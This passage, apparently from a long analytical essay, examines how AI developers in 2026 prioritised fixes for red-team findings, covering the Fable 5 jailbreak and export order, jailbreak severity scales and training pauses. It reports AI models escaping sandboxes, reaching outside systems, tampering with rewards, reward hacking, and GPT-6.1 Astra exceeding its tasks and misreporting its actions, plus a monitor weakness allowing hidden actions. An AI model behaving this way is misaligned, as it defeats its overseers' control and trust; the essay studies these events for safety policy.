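The comparison also counts everyone's costs, but the developer pays for the repair while users or strangers suffer most of the harm. If the developer counted only a tenth of the harm, waiting would cost it 17, the filter 19.4 and the separate fix 42. Waiting would then look best to the developer, although it has the highest total cost.

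### Do developers behave this way?

If developers weigh costs roughly like this, they should first fix narrow findings that are cheap to repair. Microsoft's outdated video component and OpenAI's Atlas prompt injections fit this pattern, since both got quick repairs. But both faults also gave attackers a way into a system, so a developer who ranked findings by danger alone would have fixed them quickly too. A good test would need a trivial finding that was cheap to fix and a serious one that was expensive to fix, both arriving at the same time. No developer seems to have published such a pair.

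How easily a fault can be repaired seems to matter more than how widely it is spread across a model's behaviour. Thinly spread faults might be expected to wait, as the goblins did, but OpenAI acted within days on GPT-4o's flattery, which could turn up in any conversation. The harm was large, and OpenAI could easily undo the fault because the previous version was still available.

A fault that nobody measures is likely to miss the repair queue, because its weekly harm is counted as zero. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a test for gender bias in an image generator. The testers asked for people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without naming a gender, generated 50 images for each prompt and labelled the genders by hand. A single picture of a male boss with a female secretary isn't a fault that a user could report. The bias shows only in the proportions across many images, so somebody has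 to test for it. Flattery was in a similar position before April 2025, because OpenAI had no launch test for it.

Other findings never reach the queue because the developer doesn't accept them. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that most labs exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Anthropic's programme for Fable 5 is more open than most, as anyone can submit a cybersecurity jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement and can report the same technique to other companies. But it pays nothing and doesn't cover jailbreaks for biological or chemical weapons.

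Late findings should get filters, because in the example a filter saves 7 units for every week of waiting. In the ten-week training cycle described earlier, a finding reported in week 2 waits 8 weeks, so a filter saves 56 units. A finding reported in week 4, after the deadline for new data, waits 16 weeks, so a filter saves 112 units. If the filter cost 80 units to build, only the late finding would justify one. The instruction against goblins in GPT-5.5 fits this pattern well. Fable 5 fits less clearly, because Anthropic would probably have chosen a classifier regardless of when the finding arrived.

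### The Fable 5 bypass

The best-documented repair decision of 2026 began when Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to read a codebase and look for flaws, which sounds like an ordinary request. The model found several and wrote code to exploit one of them.

Anthropic had released the model on Tuesday 9 June. The administration had asked for feedback, and on Thursday Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, raised the bypass with it, according to Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, which relays reporting by Politico. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. On Friday senior officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House cyber director Sean Cairncross, tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, joined three calls and argued that the officials had misunderstood the problem.

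The export-control order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon, Eastern time. It banned access for foreign nationals, including those among Anthropic's employees, and the company suspended both models. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Willison (2026) describes running a script that sent the model a short greeting every minute until his access ended at 9:59 p.m.

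In the statement Willison quotes, Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Anthropic had seen a demonstration and described the vulnerabilities in it as minor, relatively simple and already known.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and even Haiku 4.5 could write the exploit. Anthropic concluded that the bypass exposed none of Mythos 5's special abilities and involved only routine defensive work.

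That is a strong argument about the danger, but a weaker defence of the safeguards. In the list of intended behaviour it published in July, Anthropic classes finding flaws that other tools can find as low-risk, and the classifiers often block it only as part of the safety margin. Anthropic classes writing exploits as high-risk, and the classifiers are supposed to block it. By Anthropic's rules, then, the exploit writing in the Amazon demonstration was a failure of the safeguards, even if a much weaker model could have done the same thing.

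Anthropic's repair was a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms in routine coding. Anthropic says what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice.

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days some users complained that coding had become more restricted and that the model still blocked basic biology questions. Anthropic replied that some routine coding tasks would go to Opus 4.8 and that it would try to reduce the false alarms over the following weeks.

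### The government's position

Nearly a week after the order, the government had not formally stated what Anthropic had done wrong, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *The White House blocked Anthropic's most powerful AI*, which relays WIRED's reporting. Most of what is public comes from posts on X and anonymous officials.

David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, wrote that the administration had acted reluctantly after Amodei refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's reaction to the concerns, which the official called "recklessness", had led to the export controls (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). So the complaint was at least partly about how Anthropic responded to the finding.

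*How Anthropic lost the White House's trust — and then its flagship product*, a Washington Post story in The Spokesman-Review, also describes an older quarrel, citing two White House officials. They said the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, then learned that about 50 more already had it. Anthropic took days to name them, and one was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Officials began to consider export controls at that point, weeks before Amazon's report. They also complained that they had asked for Anthropic's technical experts on Friday morning but the experts didn't reach Washington until Sunday night.

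Anthropic's side disputes much of this. A person close to the company said that it never withheld the name and that the first threat of export controls came on the Friday. A spokesperson said senior technical staff had met officials online throughout the weekend.

The same story says that to have the order lifted, Anthropic had to account for everyone who had received Mythos and strengthen the protections on Fable 5. No classifier could do the first, so the 18 days between the order and the announcement of the repair are a poor measure of how long the repair took.

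The government may also have had evidence that it didn't publish. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says researchers at several other companies had reportedly also jailbroken Fable 5, and it treats the severity as unresolved. Outside specialists mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, reviewed the report and thought the model behaved as it should when asked to find and patch bugs, according to The Coffman Chronicle's *White House Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models Escalate Fight*. Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief, said the government had given Fable "the death penalty" for a speeding ticket. He was one of more than 100 security executives and experts who urged the government to ease the restrictions.

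### Severity or pressure?

Outside pressure very probably set the priority of this repair. Anthropic rated the bypass as minor before and after its review, and it already expected people to find many minor jailbreaks. Without that pressure, it would probably have queued the technique as usual for the next classifier update.

The order made delaying the fix much worse for Anthropic. Before it, a week's delay risked only the harm the bypass could do, which Anthropic thought was close to nothing. Afterwards, a week's delay kept the company's most important product offline for another week. The cost of building the classifier and the harm to programmers whose code it would wrongly flag were the same before and after that Friday, but with the whole product offline, almost any number of false alarms was worth accepting.

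CNAS notes that, according to the documentation Anthropic published with Fable 5, the UK AI Security Institute jailbroke the model in single exchanges within hours and extended the technique to long agentic tasks within days. That sounds at least as serious as Amazon's finding that the model could be made to review a codebase, but the institute's finding wasn't followed by an export order. The cases aren't fully comparable, since the institute was testing by arrangement and Amazon's report reached officials who already distrusted Anthropic.

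Severity still played some part. A report that Fable 5 had written a tasteless poem would not have reached the Treasury Secretary, and the exploit code, though simple, was clearly something the safeguards were meant to prevent.

Outside pressure isn't necessarily a bad way to set priorities. A developer that counts only a tenth of the harm will wait too long to fix a finding, and a regulator, a customer or a newspaper can make it count more. But the pressure should be roughly proportional to the harm. In June it reflected a dispute over a telecommunications company as well as a fault in Fable 5, and some of the burden fell on people debugging ordinary code.

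### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic proposed a common severity scale with four criteria so that developers and governments could agree on which findings are urgent.

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. A technique that only produces what a free scanner can find scores zero.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
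- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A published prompt scores the maximum, and one that took months of specialist work and remains confidential scores zero.

Anthropic's July draft adds the four scores to give a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. Staff can raise the final level above the calculated one but cannot lower it.

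The draft illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The draft assumes that no other tool could find the flaw that month, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have scored high. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw. A finding can therefore become less severe while it waits in the backlog.

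The Amazon bypass would probably be CJS-0 under this rule, since weaker models did the same work. The rule is sensible, but Anthropic had just been making the same argument to the government, so it was a good idea to look for partners before calling the rule a standard.

The Frontier Model Forum has since published version 1.0 of its own framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then. The framework scores four similar criteria from zero to three. Two measure how serious a technique is and two measure how likely attackers are to use it. Capability gain sets both an upper and a lower limit on the final rating. Developers should still handle a finding that scores zero under their ordinary policies.

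CNAS proposed a third set of criteria in June, for the government's use.

| What it measures | Anthropic's July draft | Frontier Model Forum 1.0 | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What attackers gain | Capability gain | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many uses it has | Breadth | Capability scope | Universality |
| How easy it is to use | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment | Partly diffusion |
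| How easily it spreads | Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Diffusion |
| Whether it works in long conversations and agentic tasks | No separate score | No separate score | Depth |
| Cost and side effects of the repair | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

CNAS goes furthest in linking the score to a response. It suggests a range from patching the jailbreak, through wider corrections to the safeguards and identity checks, to cutting off public access. Under such a scheme, officials could have tried several steps before issuing an order that took the model offline, though the order formally required an identity check that Anthropic couldn't carry out.

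### Should the score include the cost of repair?

None of the three frameworks measures what a repair costs or whom it hurts, for good reasons. An expensive repair doesn't make a jailbreak less dangerous, and a score that combined danger and cost could rate a harmless fault the same as a severe one that is hard to fix. The developer also knows the cost of its own repairs best and has a reason to exaggerate it. Outsiders can check capability gain by giving the same task to other models, as Anthropic did, but they can't check a claim that a fix would take ten engineers a month. The cost also differs between companies, while the Forum wants one rating for all of them.

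People use severity scores to decide which findings to fix first, but severity alone can give the wrong order. Suppose a team has two findings and can repair only one at a time. The first causes 10 units of harm a week and takes five weeks to repair, while the second causes 6 a week and takes one week. If the team starts with the more severe finding, the first does 50 units of harm before it is fixed and the second does 36, for a total of 86. If it starts with the quicker repair, the second does 6 and the first does 60, for a total of 66. The better rule is to start with the finding that has the highest weekly harm divided by repair time.

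A severity score also doesn't measure how the repair will affect people. A critical rating creates pressure to block something quickly, even if the block could also stop a programmer from getting help with a harmless bug.

The July draft lets staff raise a finding's level if the jailbreak exploits something fundamental that will take a long time to patch. This makes sense in the cost comparison, because a slower repair means more weeks of harm. But the draft has no corresponding reduction for a finding whose only available repair would block thousands of harmless requests.

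On balance, the cost of a repair should stay out of the severity score, but developers should publish it alongside the score. For Fable 5, Anthropic gave the share of attacks that the new classifier blocks but no figure for the increase in false alarms, so outsiders could not weigh the benefit of the year's most closely watched repair against its cost.

### Raising the price of an attack

Repairing one fault often does not stop a determined attacker from causing the same harm, because the attacker can use a different technique. The comparison so far has treated each finding separately and does not account for this.

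Bullwinkel and colleagues recommended repeated cycles of attack and repair to make attacks cost more than they are worth, a goal they took from ordinary computer security. Because a repair can introduce new risks, they suggested that attackers and defenders work together continuously, an approach called purple teaming, instead of doing one round of tests and one of fixes. In January 2025 they thought that most models were cheap to jailbreak and that this was why real attackers seldom used sophisticated methods. They hoped that layers of defence would largely contain prompt injections, as they have buffer overflows, a class of memory bug that was a major problem in the early 2000s.

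The value of a repair depends on which other attacks remain open. Suppose an attacker can choose between three techniques that cost $60, $70 and $5,000 to find. Repairing only the cheapest raises the price of an attack by $10, so a developer might reasonably put it off. Repairing the second as well raises the price to $5,000. A developer that judges the two findings one at a time may repair neither, although repairing both would be well worth the expense. This is a strong reason to group findings by the attacks that would remain after they are repaired.

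Recent tests suggest that the cost of an attack now varies greatly between models. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, combined more than 60 published jailbreak techniques and ran 1,500 attacks against each of four leading models. It counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject such as chemical weapons or hacking. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) puts the cost of finding a universal attack at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending about $14,200.

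The last figure is a minimum for one method built from public techniques. The UK AI Security Institute often found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 within hours, so a skilled team with good access may need much less. Still, the gap between the models is too large to be a product of the method, and it fits the view that sustained work on safeguards makes attacks more expensive.

The results also show a limit to how much protection one developer can provide. If Fable 5 refuses, an attacker who needs only an ordinarily capable model can use one that costs $58 to break. Capability gain accounts for this by comparing the help a jailbreak provides with what is available elsewhere. A careless developer can therefore lower the severity of findings in everyone else's models. If all developers then postponed their repairs because a competitor's model offered the same help, attacks would stay cheap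 everywhere.

The argument also doesn't apply to faults that involve no attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues complain that most safety research assumes hostile users and overlooks the ways systems fail by accident. Someone who gets dangerous advice from a fictional nurse isn't trying to break anything, and making jailbreaks harder won't protect them. The finding would score zero for capability gain on Anthropic's scale, which would end the scoring.

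## When does a finding stop training or a release?

A developer can also stop a training run or delay a launch until a fault is under control. Anthropic and OpenAI both did this several times in 2026. The June suspension of Fable 5 is not one of these cases, because a government order caused it. Most of the findings came from watching models in training and testing rather than from a red team's report, but the developers still had to choose between repairing the fault now and carrying on.

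### What stopping buys

A fault that the rewards favour can get worse every day a training run continues. Stopping the run prevents that and gives staff time to look for the cause, clean up the training tasks and build better monitoring, but it delays later launches and may let rivals get ahead.

Developers lose the least training when they notice a problem early. In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking while training Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the Mythos line. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive caveats to its answers to collect a reward meant to encourage honesty. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a saved copy of the model from before the reward hacking appeared, and changed the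 tasks that had taught it. With the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic detected reward hacking only late in training, when going back far enough would probably have meant discarding much of the run.

### Anthropic's month-long freeze

A reinforcement-learning environment consists of a practice task, the tools the model may use, and the program that scores its work. If the scoring has a loophole, or the task is impossible without cheating, training rewards the model for cheating.

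By spring 2026 Anthropic was making environments faster than it could check them. Software reviewed them all, but a person had to rule on each one it flagged, and Anthropic found flaws faster than it could fix them. It also found that it had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before answering, in some runs. The company tries hard to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning.

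In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. Staff rebuilt the software behind them and wrote a specification that every environment and reward had to meet. They flagged over 10% of the environments for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. Each flagged environment had to be fixed and recertified before it could return to training.

A freeze can work better than more reviewing. Suppose a company adds 300 environments a week and can check 200. After eight weeks, 800 are unchecked. Reviewers could clear them all during a four-week freeze, but without one they would have to check 500 a week to finish in the same time. Once the freeze ends, the backlog grows by 100 a week again unless reviewing gets faster or fewer environments arrive, which is probably why Anthropic also rebuilt its review process.

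Some flawed environments still got through. In some cases, human reviewers had dismissed correct flags as false alarms, and Anthropic is now tightening the rules for dismissing flags.

To see what the flaws could do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that it knew to be hackable. In simulated tests, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, did these things much less. This is strong evidence that such environments can cause severe faults, but weaker evidence that the freeze prevented any, because a model trained only on environments with known loopholes encounters far more of them than one trained on the ordinary mix.

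### The reassigned engineers

A separate effort to harden Anthropic's own security also began in early April. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left pretraining and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

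Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* lists these moves among the changes that followed Anthropic's July security incidents, but Anthropic's post dates them months earlier. They were a response to a growing risk rather than a particular finding, since Mythos had become worth stealing and the company had expanded its own use of AI agents. Anthropic says the work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, which is where the next problems arose.

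### Restarting without a root cause

On 30 July Anthropic reported that Claude models had got into real computer systems during outside security tests. It paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its internal ones, and stopped using higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

Restarting depended mostly on better monitoring. Anthropic built a classifier that detects a model trying to escape its test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic had to change the version used in training so that the model wouldn't learn to evade it. Outside testers had to agree to seal off their sandboxes, check that each exercise was solvable, and state in the prompt what the model may not touch. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for a manual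 review or an updated classifier.

The search for a cause took longer. Anthropic later published an assessment of the three July incidents and a fourth that it had found in August. It attributed them to recklessness and to biased reasoning, meaning that the models read the evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. Staff examined models and training data back to the Claude 4 series but could not identify a single root cause of the biased reasoning. It appeared in training transcripts, but its rate did not rise as training went on, which suggests that the training environments weren't directly rewarding it.

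Anthropic had therefore restarted most training before anyone could explain the fault. That can be reasonable, because developers can sometimes repair a fault without explaining it. Adding more alignment training environments reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. When Anthropic rebuilt one of the incidents as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The later models are clearly better, but a 30% failure rate means the problem is far from fixed, and Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts real-world behaviour.

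Anthropic's live classifiers reliably caught the behaviour when tested, but a second monitor, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real.

### OpenAI's pause in August

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then decided case by case which could resume. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, described three restrictions.

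- A two-week pause in reinforcement learning covered the latest models intended for release. OpenAI used the time to strengthen and attack its own research environments and to extend its monitoring.
- The largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI wanted evidence from smaller runs first that the model behaved well and that the safeguards worked.
- Work on Astra, then unreleased, had to meet stricter security rules because the model might have reached "Critical", a threshold for cybersecurity ability in OpenAI's own safety framework. OpenAI had paused any Astra work that fell short on 7 August, and a significant number of tasks were still waiting on 18 August. Safety and alignment work was first in line to move to the new systems.

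OpenAI says that meeting the new standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no total. It published a figure only for monitoring, which adds about 20% to the computing used by the work being monitored. With a fixed amount of computing, a developer could do only about 83% as much of that work as before (1 ÷ 1.2). Unlike the two lost weeks, this extra computing is needed for as long as the monitoring continues.

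*“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still expected to launch new models soon and said the two-week training pause would affect later releases. It also relays online commenters' objections that outsiders could not see any evidence that the safeguards were now good enough, and that a laboratory could use safety as an excuse to pause a training run that was going badly. The second objection is hard to rule out in general, but it fits this case poorly because the break-in at Hugging Face was real and OpenAI had to repair the environments anyway.

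### The eleven days in September

On 20 September a research model in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool-using work with its most capable models but kept its public products running.

An automated monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes, and reviewers received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours after the alarm, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In August, OpenAI had said that its teams should pause an activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. That rule covers likely breaches of critical security boundaries. OpenAI may not have classified this incident as one, but two and a half hours is slow by that standard.

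OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary of OpenAI's November policy by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The faster shutdown would save little time if people spent most of the two and a half hours deciding whether to stop.

OpenAI decided not to restart the affected run. The run's rewards already penalised this kind of escape, so more of the same training was unlikely to fix the problem, and OpenAI planned a fresh run with additional alignment measures. It had let GPT-5.5 finish training despite the model's goblin metaphors, but those posed no danger during training.

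Before the rest of the work resumed on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of the research environments. They found previously unknown software flaws, ways to escape virtual machines (software that imitates a separate computer) and a hidden channel for communicating through a processor's cache. OpenAI patched its systems and reported flaws to the software's maintainers. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI says the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. It has also made such large-scale attacks part of its safety cases, the documented arguments it uses to decide whether training can go ahead.

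OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, on a stored copy of web pages. It will keep doing so until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it did not say what that would require, as Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out.

OpenAI resumed training before outside evaluators had verified its security fixes. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research had reviewed the company's internal systems earlier in 2026. One weakness they found could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but on 22 October the two organisations said they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Work had also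 gone ahead without an independent retest after the UK AI Security Institute received a faulty version in April.

### The release that OpenAI dropped

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September after internal tests. The model sometimes went beyond its assigned task without asking permission, and it didn't always report accurately what it had done. It also did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. The model that escaped on 20 September was a different one.

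The fault is a regression that probably came from a trade-off in training. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had to balance making the model persistent on hard tasks against keeping it within its limits. An interim measure would have been awkward because, although a filter can block a forbidden action, catching a false report means comparing the model's claims with everything it did, perhaps over hours of work.

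Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra also caused relatively little disruption. Nobody depended on it yet and its predecessor was already on sale, so users only missed out on an improvement. After the flattery episode of 2025, OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch. Shelving Astra is the clearest public sign that it has kept that promise.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, 50 days after the news that OpenAI had dropped 6.1. That is hardly enough time to pretrain a large model, so OpenAI probably either gave the existing model more post-training or already had a successor under way. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the launch fell just before Anthropic's stock-market debut, so OpenAI was still under commercial pressure.

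### What the cases have in common

These findings may have changed the schedule, when most don't, because they were severe, their cause seemed to lie in training, and no interim measure seemed good enough. This explanation fits some of the cases better than others.

| Interruption | Severity | Cause in training? | Why an interim measure fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic discards three days, February | Moderate, but growing | Yes | The model was still learning the habit |
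| Anthropic freezes environments, April | Many flaws, each of a different size | Yes | New flaws arrived faster than staff could fix them |
| Anthropic pauses risky environments, after July | High | Partly, with no single cause found | Live monitoring did not exist yet |
| OpenAI pauses training, after July | High | Partly, though weak containment also mattered | Monitoring did not cover all the work |
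| OpenAI pauses training, September | Lower than in July, by OpenAI's account | Unclear | The model had got past the network filter |
| OpenAI drops GPT-6.1 Astra | High for an agent that works alone | Probably | False reports are hard to filter |

The last condition fits best. The interim measures described earlier mostly stand between a model and its customers, so they do not help when the model causes harm inside the developer's own training or testing, where nobody had thought such strong protection necessary. The pause was in effect the interim measure. In three of the six cases, developers ended it once they had built better containment or monitoring, whether or not they had removed the fault from the model.

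The nurse stories would never stop a training run, because they do harm only when a user asks for them.

### Do findings override schedules?

The pauses are good evidence that a finding can override a schedule. OpenAI abandoned a training run and a finished model within about a week of each other, while it was competing hard with Anthropic. In August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) called the Astra slowdown possibly the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its own models over cybersecurity.

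A more sceptical view is that the developers acted only once the public was watching. OpenAI's first pause followed a break-in at another company. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that on 19 August Anthropic was still saying its guardrails prevented behaviour that might require such a pause. Twelve days later Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* reports that in February Anthropic had withdrawn an earlier pledge to pause, arguing that the world would be less safe if one laboratory stopped while its rivals continued.

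The dates don't support the strongest version of this view. Anthropic discarded training in February and froze its environments in April, months before its incidents became public. OpenAI says its September pause began on the day of the escape, five days before the announcement. But the public learned of the February and April decisions only from a post that Anthropic published while under criticism, when it had a strong reason to mention them. Developers don't publish the cases where they found something troubling and kept training, so outsiders can't tell how often a finding stops it.

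The public incidents probably mattered most because they gave developers more to lose by carrying on, as the export order did after the Fable 5 bypass. After July, a developer that kept training risked a second scandal while regulators were already paying attention. But the pressure was much closer to proportionate to the harm than it was in the Fable 5 case.

None of these pauses was a general halt. OpenAI's smaller training runs continued in August, and its products stayed online in September. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that employees of both companies told Axios in November that some unreleased models had become harder to control and might never reach the public. Neither company has announced that it will stop releasing models.

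No published finding prompted the longest planned delay so far. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic wanted stronger alignment and security first. Dozens of engineers had already moved to safety and related work, and more than 100 other employees were to follow, while smaller research runs continued. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its security by January.

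This is the best evidence against the sceptics, since Anthropic moved a costly stage of training before anything had gone wrong with the new model. But the announcement came after a summer of incidents, in an essay arguing for laws that would also bind Anthropic's competitors, so the evidence isn't clean. Pausing before pretraining also has a practical advantage over the earlier pauses, because there is no half-finished run to throw away and Anthropic can use whatever it learns about bad environments from the start of the model's training.
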